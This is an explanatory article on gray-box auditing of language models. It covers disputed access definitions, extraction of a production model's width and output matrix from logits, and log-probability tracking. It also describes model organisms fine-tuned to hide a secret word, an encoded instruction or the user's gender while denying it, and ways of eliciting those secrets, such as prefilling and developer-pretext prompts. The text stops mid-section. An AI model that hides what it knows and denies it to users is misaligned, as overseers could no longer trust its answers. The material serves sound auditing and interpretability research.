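# Gray-Box Methods and the Boundary Between Black-Box and White-Box Interpretability

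## What black-box, gray-box and white-box mean

Gray-box methods are ways to investigate an artificial intelligence (AI) model with more information than its answers provide, but without full access to its inner workings. Researchers use them mostly on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. For instance, an investigator may read the probabilities that a model gave to words it did not produce. Gray-box methods lie between black-box testing, where the investigator only sends inputs and reads outputs, and white-box work, where the investigator can inspect and change everything the model computes.

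The boundaries matter because of a dispute in AI safety research. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model, and mechanistic interpretability, its more ambitious branch, tries to reverse-engineer the procedures a model has learned. Some researchers expect this work to uncover flaws that outside testing would miss, while others think tests that need fewer resources do about as well. To settle the dispute by counting successes, researchers must first decide which methods belong to which side, and the published definitions disagree. For example, some papers classify reading token probabilities as black-box and others as gray-box.

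### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are pieces of text such as short words or parts of longer ones. Its vocabulary is a fixed list of tokens, often more than 100,000 long. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. A separate program then picks one token at random in proportion to those probabilities, which is called sampling, and adds it to the end of the sequence. The model runs again on the longer sequence, once for each token in the reply.

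The computation passes through a stack of layers, typically several dozen. At each layer, the model holds a list of thousands of numbers, called activations, for every token in the sequence. The activations change with the input. The weights are the billions of numbers that determine how each layer transforms the activations it receives. They are adjusted during training and then stay the same for every input. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and calculate every other quantity described here.

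After the last layer, the model multiplies its activations by an output matrix, which is part of the weights, and so obtains one raw score for each token in the vocabulary. This score is the logit. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, a method for working out what a model learned in later training from the change in its logits, define it as "the pre-softmax score". Softmax is the function that turns the scores into probabilities. If z_i is the logit of token i, its probability is

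p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes them add up to one. Take a vocabulary of only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The natural logarithms of these, the log-probabilities, are about −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41. They preserve the gaps between the logits but lose their absolute level, since adding 10 to all three logits would leave the probabilities as they were. Logits therefore carry slightly more information than a full set of log-probabilities, and both carry far more than the sampled token, which is a single draw.

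A gradient measures how much one number would change if another number changed very slightly. Developers train a model by choosing a loss function, a formula for how wrong an output is, and computing the gradient of the loss with respect to every weight. They then move each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Fine-tuning applies the same procedure to an already trained model, usually with a smaller and more specific set of examples. An investigator can also take gradients with respect to the input, to see which words affect the output most. Both calculations run backward through the layers, so the investigator needs either the weights or an interface that does the calculation on the developer's machines.

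A chat model still works by continuing a sequence of tokens. To make it hold conversations, developers train it on text in a fixed format, the chat template, in which special tokens mark the start and end of each turn. Each kind of turn has its own opening marker. The system turn holds standing instructions from whoever deploys the model, the user turn holds the user's message, and the assistant turn holds the model's reply. In ordinary use, the interface inserts the markers and the user supplies only the text between them.

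An investigator who controls the raw sequence can prompt the model in more ways. Prefilling means writing the first words of the assistant's turn and having the model continue from them. In user persona sampling, the investigator opens a user turn and has the model write what the user would say. Text completion gives the chat model plain text to continue, without any turn markers.

### Model organisms, probes and sparse autoencoders

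Researchers need a model with a known flaw to test whether a detection method works. They deliberately build such models and call them model organisms, after the fruit flies and mice used in biology. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned one model to give hints about a secret word without ever stating it, and another to tailor its advice to the user's gender while denying that it knows the gender. Because the researchers planted the secret, they can check whether an investigator's guess is correct.

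A probe is a small classifier that detects one property from a model's activations. Researchers train it to tell apart labeled examples, such as activations from many honest replies and many lies. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained probes with 1,200 to 30,000 parameters (weights) for four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. They use "probe" more broadly than most, to mean a detector trained on whatever the auditor can see, even if that is only the text of the reply.

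Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't require the investigator to decide in advance what to look for. It is a second network, trained to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of features from a very large set, with only a few active at a time. The features are initially unlabeled. Cywiński and colleagues describe labeling a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly, finding the tokens it most resembles, or having a language model write a description.

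The logit lens is simpler. The investigator takes the activations of a middle layer, multiplies them by the model's output matrix, and reads off the tokens with the highest probability. The result shows roughly what the model would have predicted if its computation had stopped at that layer.

### Terms from software and security testing

Since the 1940s engineers have called a component a black box when they describe it only by its inputs and outputs. Software and security testers adopted the term and added "gray box" and "white box". The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes the three kinds of testing by how much knowledge of the tested system's internal structure they assume. *Black box testing* assumes none, *focused testing* (NIST's entry for gray-box testing) assumes some, and *White Box Testing* assumes "explicit and substantial knowledge".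 Researchers who study attacks on machine-learning systems use the terms in the same way. In a presentation for NIST, Vassilev classifies such attacks as white-, gray- or black-box by how much the attacker knows.

In these fields, the terms black-box, gray-box and white-box describe how much a person knows about a system. In work on language models, they have come to describe a person's access, meaning which numbers, files and controls the developer has provided. The difference is small for ordinary software, because programmers write source code for other people to read, and a tester who can open it can usually find out how the program works. But an auditor can have all of a language model's weights and still have no idea what procedure the model follows. AI researchers would say this auditor has white-box access, though by NIST's wording the auditor is arguably not doing white-box testing.

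*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) compares black-box access to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to also being able to inspect every component. The analogy describes access well, but a mechanic already knows what a brake or a fuel pump is for. Neural networks come with no such description of their components, and much of interpretability research is an attempt to work out what they do.

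### Three current definitions

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) took the terms black-box, gray-box and white-box from software and security testing and added two more categories. Black-box access lets a user design inputs, submit them and analyze the outputs. Gray-box access adds a limited view of the system's inner workings, such as input embeddings (the numbers that stand for each token as it enters the first layer), inner neuron activations and sampling probabilities. White-box access is full access to the system, including its weights, activations and gradients, and the ability to fine-tune it.

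Their first new category, de facto white-box access, lets a user run any process on the model indirectly, for instance through an interface on the developer's servers, but not copy the parameters. They regard it as a very light shade of gray. The second, outside-the-box access, covers information about how a developer made and deployed the model, such as source code, documentation, training data, training settings and the findings of internal evaluations. It does not include white-box access. In their table of techniques, someone with only outside-the-box access cannot even query the model.

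Two years later, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) adopted these definitions in nearly the same words in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, and specified what an evaluator may do at each level. Casper is an author of both papers. The black-box level is broad and lets the evaluator query the model before its release, sample from versions saved at different points in training, and use a "helpful-only" version that was never trained to be harmless. The evaluator may also read the raw chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer, and switch off the filters that screen prompts and replies.

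At the gray-box level, evaluators can fine-tune the model on data they choose, change the sampling algorithm, read log-probabilities and logits, observe embeddings and activations, and see the safety filters' verdicts. At the white-box level, they can also change internal states, obtain gradients, fine-tune with their own loss function, and test the safety filters separately from the model. Charnock and colleagues use a separate scale for information about training data and internal evaluations, and another for the time allowed for an evaluation.

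Cywiński and colleagues distinguish black-box from white-box methods by the form of the data exchanged between investigator and model. Black-box methods "only use token inputs to language models, and sample next tokens". This includes everything a standard interface offers, as well as what they call "non-standard affordances", such as having the model complete a half-written user turn. White-box methods assume full access to the internals, and there is no gray-box category between the two.

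| Permission or technique | Casper and colleagues | Charnock and colleagues | Cywiński and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling replies to chosen prompts | Black | Black | Black |
| Prefilling the reply, or having the model write the user's turn | No entry | No entry | Black |
| Reading token probabilities | Gray | Gray | Outside the black-box definition, with no gray class to receive it |
| Reading activations | Gray by definition, but mechanistic interpretability only from de facto white upward | Gray to observe, white to change | White |
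| Fine-tuning on custom data | De facto white and white | Gray | No entry |
| Gradients | De facto white and white | White | No separate entry |
| Training data | Outside-the-box | Separate scale for model information | No entry |

### Where the definitions conflict

The definitions disagree most clearly about fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues include it in their definition of white-box access, and their table marks it as impossible for a gray-box user. Charnock and colleagues repeat that definition, including fine-tuning, but then list fine-tuning on custom data as a gray-box permission and reserve fine-tuning with a custom loss function for white-box access. This split has a practical basis, because some companies sell fine-tuning as a service. The customer uploads examples, the company adjusts the weights, and the customer queries the resulting model without seeing its weights or gradients.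 Casper and colleagues cite OpenAI's service for GPT-3.5 as an example of running an algorithm on a model's parameters through an interface, and they classify such arrangements as de facto white-box access. Cen and Alur are closer to Charnock and colleagues, placing fine-tuning access somewhere between black-box access and access to the weights.

Casper and colleagues include inner neuron activations among the things a gray-box user may receive, but their table puts mechanistic interpretability and attacks on a model's internal representations out of reach at the gray level, even though a researcher would want activations for exactly these purposes. The caption partly explains the mismatch. Many levels of gray-box access are possible, and the table highlights attacks guided by sampling probabilities because they are a common example. The gray column therefore describes an auditor who has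 only probabilities, while the definition also allows for one who has activations. Under the table, the logit lens and the SAE require more than gray-box access, but under the definition both could count as gray-box methods. Charnock and colleagues say that gray-box access permits attacks on internal representations, but a paragraph later they give interventions on those representations as an example of white-box work.

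Both of these papers call access to token probabilities gray-box, but other recent work calls it black-box. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) uses "black-box" for a setting in which the auditor obtains the probability of every token given the text before it but lacks the model's parameters. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026), which searches for deliberately corrupted tasks in a fine-tuned model, likewise describes an auditor with full next-token distributions as having black-box access, and keeps "white-box" for one who has the weights and can read internal states. Kocher and colleagues take a middle position. They contrast their logit comparison with methods that require model internals, but also observe that shifts in the logits can reveal changes that the model's outputs do not show.

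Token probabilities can reasonably be called black-box information if the box is the network, or gray-box information if the box is the product. The network outputs a list of probabilities, and a separate program then samples a token from it, so reading the probabilities doesn't require looking inside the network. But a chatbot user sees only text unless the developer decides to release the probabilities too.

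The same ambiguity affects prefilling and user persona sampling. Cywiński and colleagues count both as black-box because the investigator only sends and receives tokens and sees none of the model's internal values. Yet many commercial interfaces accept only finished user messages and add the chat markers themselves, so an auditor with an ordinary account cannot use either technique. Charnock and colleagues' list does not settle the question by analogy, because it classes changing the sampling algorithm as gray-box, though that also yields only tokens, and access to a helpful-only version of the model as black-box, though no ordinary customer receives one.

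Definitions also differ on what white-box access includes. Casper and colleagues place source code and training methods outside the box, as facts about how the model was made. For Cen and Alur, a white-box auditor can see the weights, the training procedure and the source code, but typically not the training data.

Goyal and colleagues replace the colors with a numbered scale, which avoids having to decide where gray begins. At level 0 the auditor sees only the model's output, at level 1 also the logits or log-probabilities, and at level 2 also the activations of the last hidden layer. Each further level adds one more layer, working back toward the input. However, the scale orders only information that an auditor reads out of a model. It has no natural place for things an auditor does to a model, such as fine-tuning it or writing the start of its reply, and it is not obvious that a single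 scale could cover both. Cen and Alur rank log-probabilities above plain queries, and weights above log-probabilities because anyone with the weights can compute the log-probabilities. They rightly do not rank fine-tuning against log-probabilities, since permission for one does not give an auditor the other.

### Access and the type of claim

The labels black-box, gray-box and white-box conflate the access a method requires with the kind of claim it supports. Access means the tokens, numbers, controls or files an investigator must have to use the method. The claim can be about behavior, meaning what a model does or would do on certain inputs, or about internal computation, meaning how the model gets from input to output. Methods that need deep access often support claims about computation, but they don't have to.

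An investigator who wants to know which sentence of a prompt drove a model's decision can use occlusion or gradient saliency. Occlusion deletes one sentence at a time, reruns the model and records how the answer changes, so it requires only queries. Gradient saliency scores each part of the input by how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in it, so it requires gradients and therefore white-box or de facto white-box access. Despite this large difference in access, both methods show only that the output depends more on one sentence than on another, not what the model's layers do with either sentence. Similarly, a researcher who fine-tunes a model and then tests it has changed its weights but obtains only a test score.

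Reading activations does not guarantee a claim about computation either. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who suspects that a model panders to its users' political views. From outside, the auditor can compare the replies that self-described conservatives and liberals receive. With access to activations, the auditor can instead train a classifier to identify the kind of user from them. If the classifier succeeds, it shows that the activations contain this information, but not whether the model uses it to compose a reply. To show that, the auditor would have to intervene, for example by altering those activations and checking whether the reply changes as predicted.

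An unlimited number of internal mechanisms can produce the same outputs from the same inputs, as Claude Shannon showed for electrical networks. An investigator with only black-box access can rule out proposed mechanisms that predict the wrong outputs, but cannot tell which of the remaining ones is correct.

A comparison between white-box and black-box methods may therefore compare methods that differ in their access to the model but make the same type of claim. The secret-keeping experiments of Cywiński and colleagues are an example. Each technique, whether prefilling, the logit lens or an SAE, provides clues to a second language model, which guesses the secret. The technique's score is how often the guess is right. An SAE that scores poorly on this task has provided poor clues, but the experiment does not measure whether its features correctly describe the model's computation.

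## What token log-probabilities reveal

A model computes log-probabilities whenever it generates text, and in early 2024 OpenAI and Google both let paying customers see some of them. A customer who collected enough could work out exact numbers inside the network. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues did this for five OpenAI models, with the company's permission, in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). Both companies changed their interfaces before the paper appeared, so the experiment can no longer be repeated in the same way, but the mathematics behind it applies to almost any language model.

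### How a stack of logits gives a model's width

Call the activations after the last layer the hidden vector h, the output matrix W and the logits z. Then

z = W h

If the vocabulary has V tokens and the hidden vector has d numbers, W has V rows and d columns. The number d, called the model's hidden dimension or width, is much smaller than V. The versions of Meta's open LLaMA models that Carlini and colleagues mention have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and widths from 4,096 to 8,192. So only d numbers determine the full list of V logits.

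This example uses a vocabulary of five tokens and a width of 2. The second column of this table gives the matrix W, and the other columns give the logits for three prompts.

| Token | Row of W | Prompt 1, h = (1, 2) | Prompt 2, h = (3, 1) | Prompt 3, h = (5, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| B | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| C | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| D | (2, −1) | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| E | (−1, 3) | 5 | 0 | 10 |

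An investigator who sees only the logits can notice that the third list is twice the first plus the second. Any further prompt would also give a combination of the first two lists. The rank of a collection of lists is the largest number that can be chosen without any chosen list being a combination of the other chosen ones. Here the rank stays at 2, the model's width, however many prompts are added.

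If the columns of Q are the logit lists for n prompts, and the columns of H are the corresponding hidden vectors, then Q = W H. The rank of a product cannot exceed the rank of either factor, so the rank of Q is at most d. It equals d if the columns of W are independent and the prompts produce hidden vectors in all d directions. The investigator needs more than d prompts, because with fewer the rank equals the number of prompts.

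Real logits contain small rounding errors, so no list is an exact combination of the others and the strict rank keeps growing. Carlini and colleagues therefore computed the singular values of Q, which measure how much the lists vary along each independent direction. They sorted these from largest to smallest and looked for the sharpest drop between neighbors, where real variation ends and rounding error begins. With log-probabilities, softmax also subtracts a different constant from each list, which can raise the rank by one, but the differences between tokens' log-probabilities within a list don't contain that constant.

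The researchers first tried the method on six open models whose widths they knew. In five cases the answer was exact or one too low. The exception was GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model with a width of 768, for which they measured 757. When they inspected the model, they found that its hidden vectors occupied only about 757 dimensions, so the method had correctly measured how many dimensions the model used.

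### The measurements on OpenAI's models

OpenAI confirmed that all five measured widths were correct. At its request, the researchers did not publish the figures for the two GPT-3.5 models.

| Model | Width found | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the output matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
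| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The last column concerns a second result, the recovery of the output matrix W. The decomposition that yields the singular values also yields W G, where G is an unknown d × d matrix. In the toy model, swapping the two columns of W and the two entries of every hidden vector would leave all the logits unchanged, so no query could reveal the original order. Carlini and colleagues allowed for this by choosing the G that best aligned their matrix with the real one. The typical error per weight was then about 0.0005 for ada and 0.0007 for babbage. For comparison, in their tests on open models, a randomly initialized matrix was off by about 0.02.

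The method recovers only the last layer because it depends on that layer being a plain matrix multiplication, and the earlier layers contain nonlinear steps. The researchers saw no obvious way to extend it to those layers and no immediate practical consequence of knowing the last one.

The team's web account, also titled *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), dates the idea to 2020. The team didn't realize until October 2023 that it would work on commercial models. They notified the affected companies that December and waited the customary 90 days. Google then changed its interface, and OpenAI did so on March 3, 2024. Both restricted requests that combined log-probabilities with logit bias, a setting that raises or lowers the scores of chosen tokens. These restrictions made the measurement more expensive but still possible. Anthropic had never offered logit bias and was not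 vulnerable.

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently discovered the same weakness in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. With less than $1,000 in queries, they estimated the width of gpt-3.5-turbo at about 4,096, the kind of figure that Carlini and colleagues had withheld. They also proposed using the geometry for auditing. In the toy model, token C's logit is always the sum of A's and B's, and E's is always three times B's minus A's. A list that breaks these rules must have come from another model. The logits of real models follow far more complicated rules of the same kind, so a single full output can identify its source. The rules generally change if the output matrix is changed, but not if only earlier layers are.

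### Numerical precision from twenty log-probabilities

In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, Zhang, Rando and colleagues needed only one request to infer the number format in which a provider computes its logits. Formats with fewer bits are cheaper to run but coarser. In BF16, a 16-bit format common in AI, the available values between 1 and 2 are 1/128 apart, and those between 2 and 4 are 1/64 apart. FP32, a 32-bit format, has much finer spacing.

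Softmax hides this spacing because it subtracts the same constant from every logit, and that constant is not a multiple of it. Suppose a format could hold only multiples of a quarter, and three tokens had logits of 2.25, 1.5 and 0.25. Their log-probabilities would be about −0.475, −1.225 and −2.475. None of these is a multiple of a quarter, but adding 2.725 to each gives multiples of a quarter again.

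Zhang and colleagues search for such a constant. A BF16 logit can take at most 65,536 values, and each possible value of the first logit gives one candidate for the constant. They add each candidate to the other 19 log-probabilities and check whether every result is a value the format can hold. A wrong format is very unlikely to pass all 19 checks by chance, although two very coarse 8-bit formats can be mistaken for each other. By this test, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used FP32 logits, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used BF16, and Gemini 2.0 used FP32. These results apply only to the logits, since a provider may store the weights or run earlier layers in another format.

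### Exact facts that explain no behavior

Width and number format are properties of the network's internals, but both groups found them from outputs, so some facts about internals can be learned without access to them. Carlini and colleagues call their targets black-box models, but access to log-probabilities counts as gray-box under the definitions of Casper and colleagues.

Knowing a model's width does not explain its behavior. Two models of width 1,024, one trained to answer honestly and the other to deceive, would give the same rank. Even the recovered output matrix shows only how a final hidden vector becomes scores. An explanation of a particular answer would mostly have to come from how the earlier layers produced that vector. When Google began selling log-probabilities for its Gemini models, Dong (2025) announced in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* that the "model's reasoning is no longer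 a black box". This overstates what customers received, because they could see which other words had been likely but not what made them likely.

The facts also depend on the assumption that the provider serves an ordinary network. Strictly, the rank is a lower bound on the width of the last step. Carlini and colleagues proposed, as one defense, padding that step with extra dimensions of random noise, and they showed how this makes GPT-2 Small look 1,024 dimensions wide. An auditor checking a provider's claims would have to allow for such padding.

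### What an auditor gains

Log-probabilities are more useful to an auditor for studying behavior, especially rare behavior. Suppose that a model, asked whether to conceal a safety defect, answers "Yes" with probability 1 in 10,000. A service that received a million such questions a day would give that answer about a hundred times daily. The probability of seeing it at least once in n samples is

1 − (1 − p)^n

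If a model answers "Yes" with probability 0.0001, an auditor who can only sample its outputs needs about 30,000 samples for a 95 percent chance of seeing "Yes" at least once. An auditor who can read the log-probability of "Yes" needs one request, which returns a value of about −9.21.

This advantage is smaller in practice, because commercial interfaces usually return only the 5 to 20 likeliest tokens at each position, and an answer with a 1-in-10,000 chance may not be among them. If an answer is several tokens long, the auditor has to add up their log-probabilities. If the model could word the answer in many ways, the auditor needs the total probability of all the wordings. And if the model reasons before answering, the log-probability applies only to the reasoning it wrote in that run. The overall chance of the answer is an average over all the reasoning it might have written, so the auditor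 has to estimate it by sampling.

Log-probabilities from a single prompt also give no information about other prompts. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, study this problem with small models that always output their top-scoring token. Such a model either produces the bad output on a given input or doesn't, so they estimate the share of inputs on which it does. When that share is too small for random sampling to find, they use other methods, such as searching for inputs that trigger the output. Log-probabilities for one chosen question would not replace that search.

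A more practical use is detecting that a provider has changed its model. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the letter "x", request one token in reply and record the log-probabilities that come with it. These vary slightly even between identical requests, because a server processes many customers' requests together and may use different hardware each time. The researchers therefore average each token's log-probability over ten requests before the suspected change and ten after it, and take the mean gap between the two sets of averages. They repeatedly shuffle the twenty replies into two random groups. If random groups rarely produce a gap this large, the model has probably changed.

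The tests of log-probability tracking used 290 altered versions of five open models, made by fine-tuning, deleting weights or adding noise. Each method was scored by the probability that it rates a changed model higher than an unchanged one, where 0.5 is guessing. Log-probability tracking reached 0.915, compared with 0.878 for repeatedly asking 100 algebra questions and 0.670 for comparing samples of text. The uncertainty ranges of the first two overlap, so the overall gain in accuracy is modest. But hourly tracking for a year would cost $0.14 at GPT-4.1 prices, against $332 for the algebra questions and $146 for the text samples. Tracking was also much more sensitive to some small changes. It reliably detected the deletion of about one weight in a thousand, and even a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. All the methods struggled to detect LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that changes the weights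 much less.

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 commercial endpoints, each a particular model offered by a particular company, for more than four months. They flagged 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to open-weight models, whose users might expect to know exactly which model they are using. No company confirmed a change. Two that the researchers contacted declined to give details, and two did not reply. The method cannot distinguish a retrained model from new server software, so an auditor can use it to decide when to investigate but needs other tests to find the cause.

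Other work from 2025 and 2026, including the statistical framework for training-data auditing and *Localize-and-Detect*, uses whole distributions instead of a few top tokens. Models tend to give higher probabilities to text they trained on than to similar text they didn't, so these probabilities can expose benchmark questions that leaked into training. The choice of comparison text matters because common phrases receive high probabilities whether or not the model trained on them. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* uses the low-dimensional geometry described above to recover hidden prompts, such as a deployer's standing instructions.

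Some detectors of hallucination, the invention of false facts, also rely on token probabilities. A date that the model sampled with probability 0.3 looks the same as one it sampled with probability 0.98, but the first is more likely to be a guess. The signal is imperfect because probability can be spread over several correct phrasings, and a model can give a common misconception a probability close to 1. Log-probabilities can also reveal shifts too small to change the answer, for instance when an investigator deletes a sentence from the prompt.

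### Which providers still return them

In 2025, Chauvin and colleagues found log-probabilities at 164 of the 710 endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a service that resells access to many companies' models. Those 164 endpoints served models including OpenAI's GPT-4.1 series, every available model from xAI, and many open-weight models. Access to log-probabilities from the leading companies' newest models has since narrowed.

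OpenAI's support for log-probabilities now depends on whether a model reasons before it answers. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove log-probability settings from any request whose reasoning effort is not "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not offer "none", and OpenAI's *Changelog* entry for September 3, 2026 confirms that Astra does not support log-probabilities. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can run with reasoning off, which implies that they still return log-probabilities in that mode. Earlier models followed the same pattern. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users obtained log-probabilities from models between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 with reasoning off, though some requests for alternative tokens failed.

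Google announced log-probabilities for Gemini on its Vertex AI cloud service in July 2025 and later withdrew them. Users on Google's developer forum reported in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that the feature had worked on Gemini 3 and 3.1 and then stopped. A developer asked in another thread, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, whether the missing support was a bug, and learned from a reply that it was intentional and applied to all 3.X models. *コンテンツ生成パラメータ*, the Japanese version of Google Cloud's guide to generation settings, lists no log-probability option.

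J_Kvt could still get log-probabilities from the older Gemini 2.5 Flash. In September, however, Google (2026) limited the 2.5 models to customers who had already used them. According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes Google's notices, Google has redirected requests for 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash to newer models since December 1. The forum reply does not establish whether Gemini 4 Argon, which Google released in October, returns log-probabilities. Anthropic's leading models did not return them in early 2026.

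OpenAI and Google may have introduced these restrictions to simplify what customers can adjust, as well as to prevent leaks. OpenAI removed the controls over random sampling from the same requests, and Google deprecated its own sampling controls in July 2026. An outside auditor with an ordinary account can no longer take these measurements on GPT-6 Astra or the Gemini 3 models, and would need special access from the developer. With an open-weight model, the auditor can compute every log-probability directly, and can also check whether a company selling access to that model is serving the published weights.

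## Getting models to reveal a planted secret

Auditors sometimes want to uncover a fact that a model uses but has learned not to write. Log-probabilities may not help much, because training can push the probability of the revealing word close to zero. Cywiński and colleagues trained three models of this kind and compared ten methods for uncovering what each one concealed, including some that need only text and others that need the model's activations.

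### Three secrets and a weak auditor

The first model plays a version of the party game Taboo. It has a secret word ("gold", "moon" or "cloud", depending on the copy), gives hints about it and never writes it. The researchers fine-tuned it on 300 conversations in which a user guesses and an assistant gives hints, but the word itself never appears. One copy had to infer "gold" from hints about alchemists, wedding rings and Olympic winners. Another 150 examples showed the assistant refusing to reveal the word.

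The second model receives its secret in the prompt, which contains an ordinary question and an instruction in Base64, a standard encoding that turns text into letters and digits few people can read at sight. The instruction might be to reply in Polish, in three sentences, or in the style of a telegram. The model follows the instruction but refuses to decode it for the user.

The third model behaves as if it knew the user's gender. One copy was trained on replies that suit a woman, and another on replies that suit a man. In the first copy's training data, a user asks about iron without mentioning their gender, and the assistant gives the recommended amount for women, 18 milligrams a day. When a user asks "What is my gender?", the assistant replies that it can't determine this.

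The word and gender models are versions of Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model with nine billion parameters. The encoded instruction required a model that could read Base64, so the researchers used Meta's larger Llama 3.3 70B. Before the audit, they checked that the models had learned their secrets. The gender model, for example, answered 400 two-choice questions about the user's body and habits roughly as well as the original Gemma did when the prompt stated the user's gender.

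The auditor, the language model that guesses the secret from each technique's clues, is smaller than the model it audits. Cywiński and colleagues chose a smaller auditor because human and machine overseers may one day have to check systems more capable than themselves. For the encoded instruction, they also needed an auditor that couldn't decode the Base64 itself, so they used Llama 3.1 8B. They tell the auditor what kind of secret to look for, and it gets one guess at the word or the gender and five at the instruction. GPT-4 rates how close each of the five guesses is in meaning to the real instruction, and the best rating counts. Scores for the instruction are therefore averages of these best ratings, out of 100, while the other scores are percentages of correct guesses.

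Each audit starts from one of two sets of prompts. Standard prompts are requests a normal user might make, such as asking for a hint or for advice on posture at a desk. Direct prompts demand the secret, often under a pretext, such as claiming to be a developer running a test. A reply to a standard prompt may contain traces of the secret, unlike a refusal of a direct prompt. Given only the prompt and the reply, the auditor named the taboo word 42 percent of the time on standard prompts and 1 percent of the time on direct ones.

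### Prefilling and user persona sampling

Refusals in the training data tend to open with words like "I'm sorry, but I can't", and once a model has written those words, the most likely continuation is the rest of a refusal. With prefilling, the investigator writes the start of the assistant's turn instead, using words like "My secret is:" that make a secret the most likely continuation.

Suppose a model begins to disclose its secret in 1 of every 1,000 replies, and completes that opening with the true secret 95 times in 100. Ordinary sampling would reveal the secret about once in 1,050 replies (0.001 × 0.95 = 0.00095), while prefilling the opening would reveal it 95 times in 100. A prefilled answer is therefore evidence of what the model has learned, but a poor guide to how often it would disclose the secret to a user. The answer can also be false, because a model with no secret will complete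 the sentence too.

User persona sampling has the model write as the user. In Cywiński and colleagues' version, the investigator writes a short exchange in which a user asks for the secret and the assistant declines, adding that the user can probably guess it. The investigator then starts the user's next turn with a few words, such as "Yes, it's:", and the model finishes the sentence.

The idea comes from Marks and colleagues, who proposed it in 2025 in work on a model with a hidden objective. The reasoning is that a chat model learns to predict text for each role. Training on examples in which the assistant refuses makes refusal more likely after the marker that opens an assistant turn. The examples don't include users withholding information, so the training may barely change the model's predictions for the user's turn. The argument is especially plausible for the gender model, because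 it has learned a fact about the user, and users have no reason to hide their gender when they write about themselves.

The argument is weaker for the taboo word. The word appears nowhere in the training conversations, in either the user's or the assistant's turns, so every guess the users make is wrong.

### The logit lens

Prefilling and persona sampling both depend on the model eventually writing the secret down. The logit lens looks for it in the activations. In the networks behind chatbots, each layer adds its result to a running total and passes the total on. After the last layer the model normalizes this total, which means rescaling it to a standard size, before it computes the logits and probabilities. The running total after a middle layer is a list of the same length, so an investigator can put it through the same steps. If h is the activation at the chosen layer and W the output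 matrix, then

p = softmax(W · norm(h))

Suppose an activation is (2, 1) after normalization, and the vocabulary has three tokens whose rows in the output matrix are (1, 1) for "gold", (1, 0) for "the" and (0, 1) for "moon". The logit of "gold" is 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3, and the same calculation gives 2 for "the" and 1 for "moon". After softmax, the lens gives "gold" about 67 percent, "the" 24 percent and "moon" 9 percent.

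The model's actual output can be quite different. If the later layers change the activation to (3, −2), the logits become 1, 3 and −2, and the model writes "the" with a probability of about 88 percent, while "gold" drops to 12 percent. Someone reading the middle layer would have a good guess at the secret, even though the reply doesn't reveal it.

The lens, like a classifier trained on activations, cannot show whether later layers use the information it finds. A low probability is weak evidence that the secret is absent, since a layer can hold information in a form that the output matrix does not decode. The lens also reads one token at a time, so it works much better for a secret like "gold" than for one like "exaggerate wildly when the user asks about money".

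Cywiński and colleagues also tried three relatives of the lens. One skips the normalization and the output matrix and looks for the tokens whose input embeddings lie closest to the activation. The other two use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) that other researchers had already trained on the original model, and give the auditor either descriptions of the active features or the tokens that those features most resemble. So many features are active at once that the researchers had to rank them:

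score = average activation × log(1 / d)

where d is the share of all text on which the feature is active. A feature with an average activation of 10 that is active on half of all tokens scores 10 × 0.69 = 6.9. A feature with an average activation of only 2 scores 18.4 if it is active on one token in 10,000, and so ranks higher. This keeps features for commas and common grammar from crowding out the ones specific to the conversation.

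### From deleted facts to taboo words

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in a 2020 post about OpenAI's GPT models, as a way to see how a prediction develops from layer to layer. Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023) used it in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?* to test whether a fact had really been deleted from a model.

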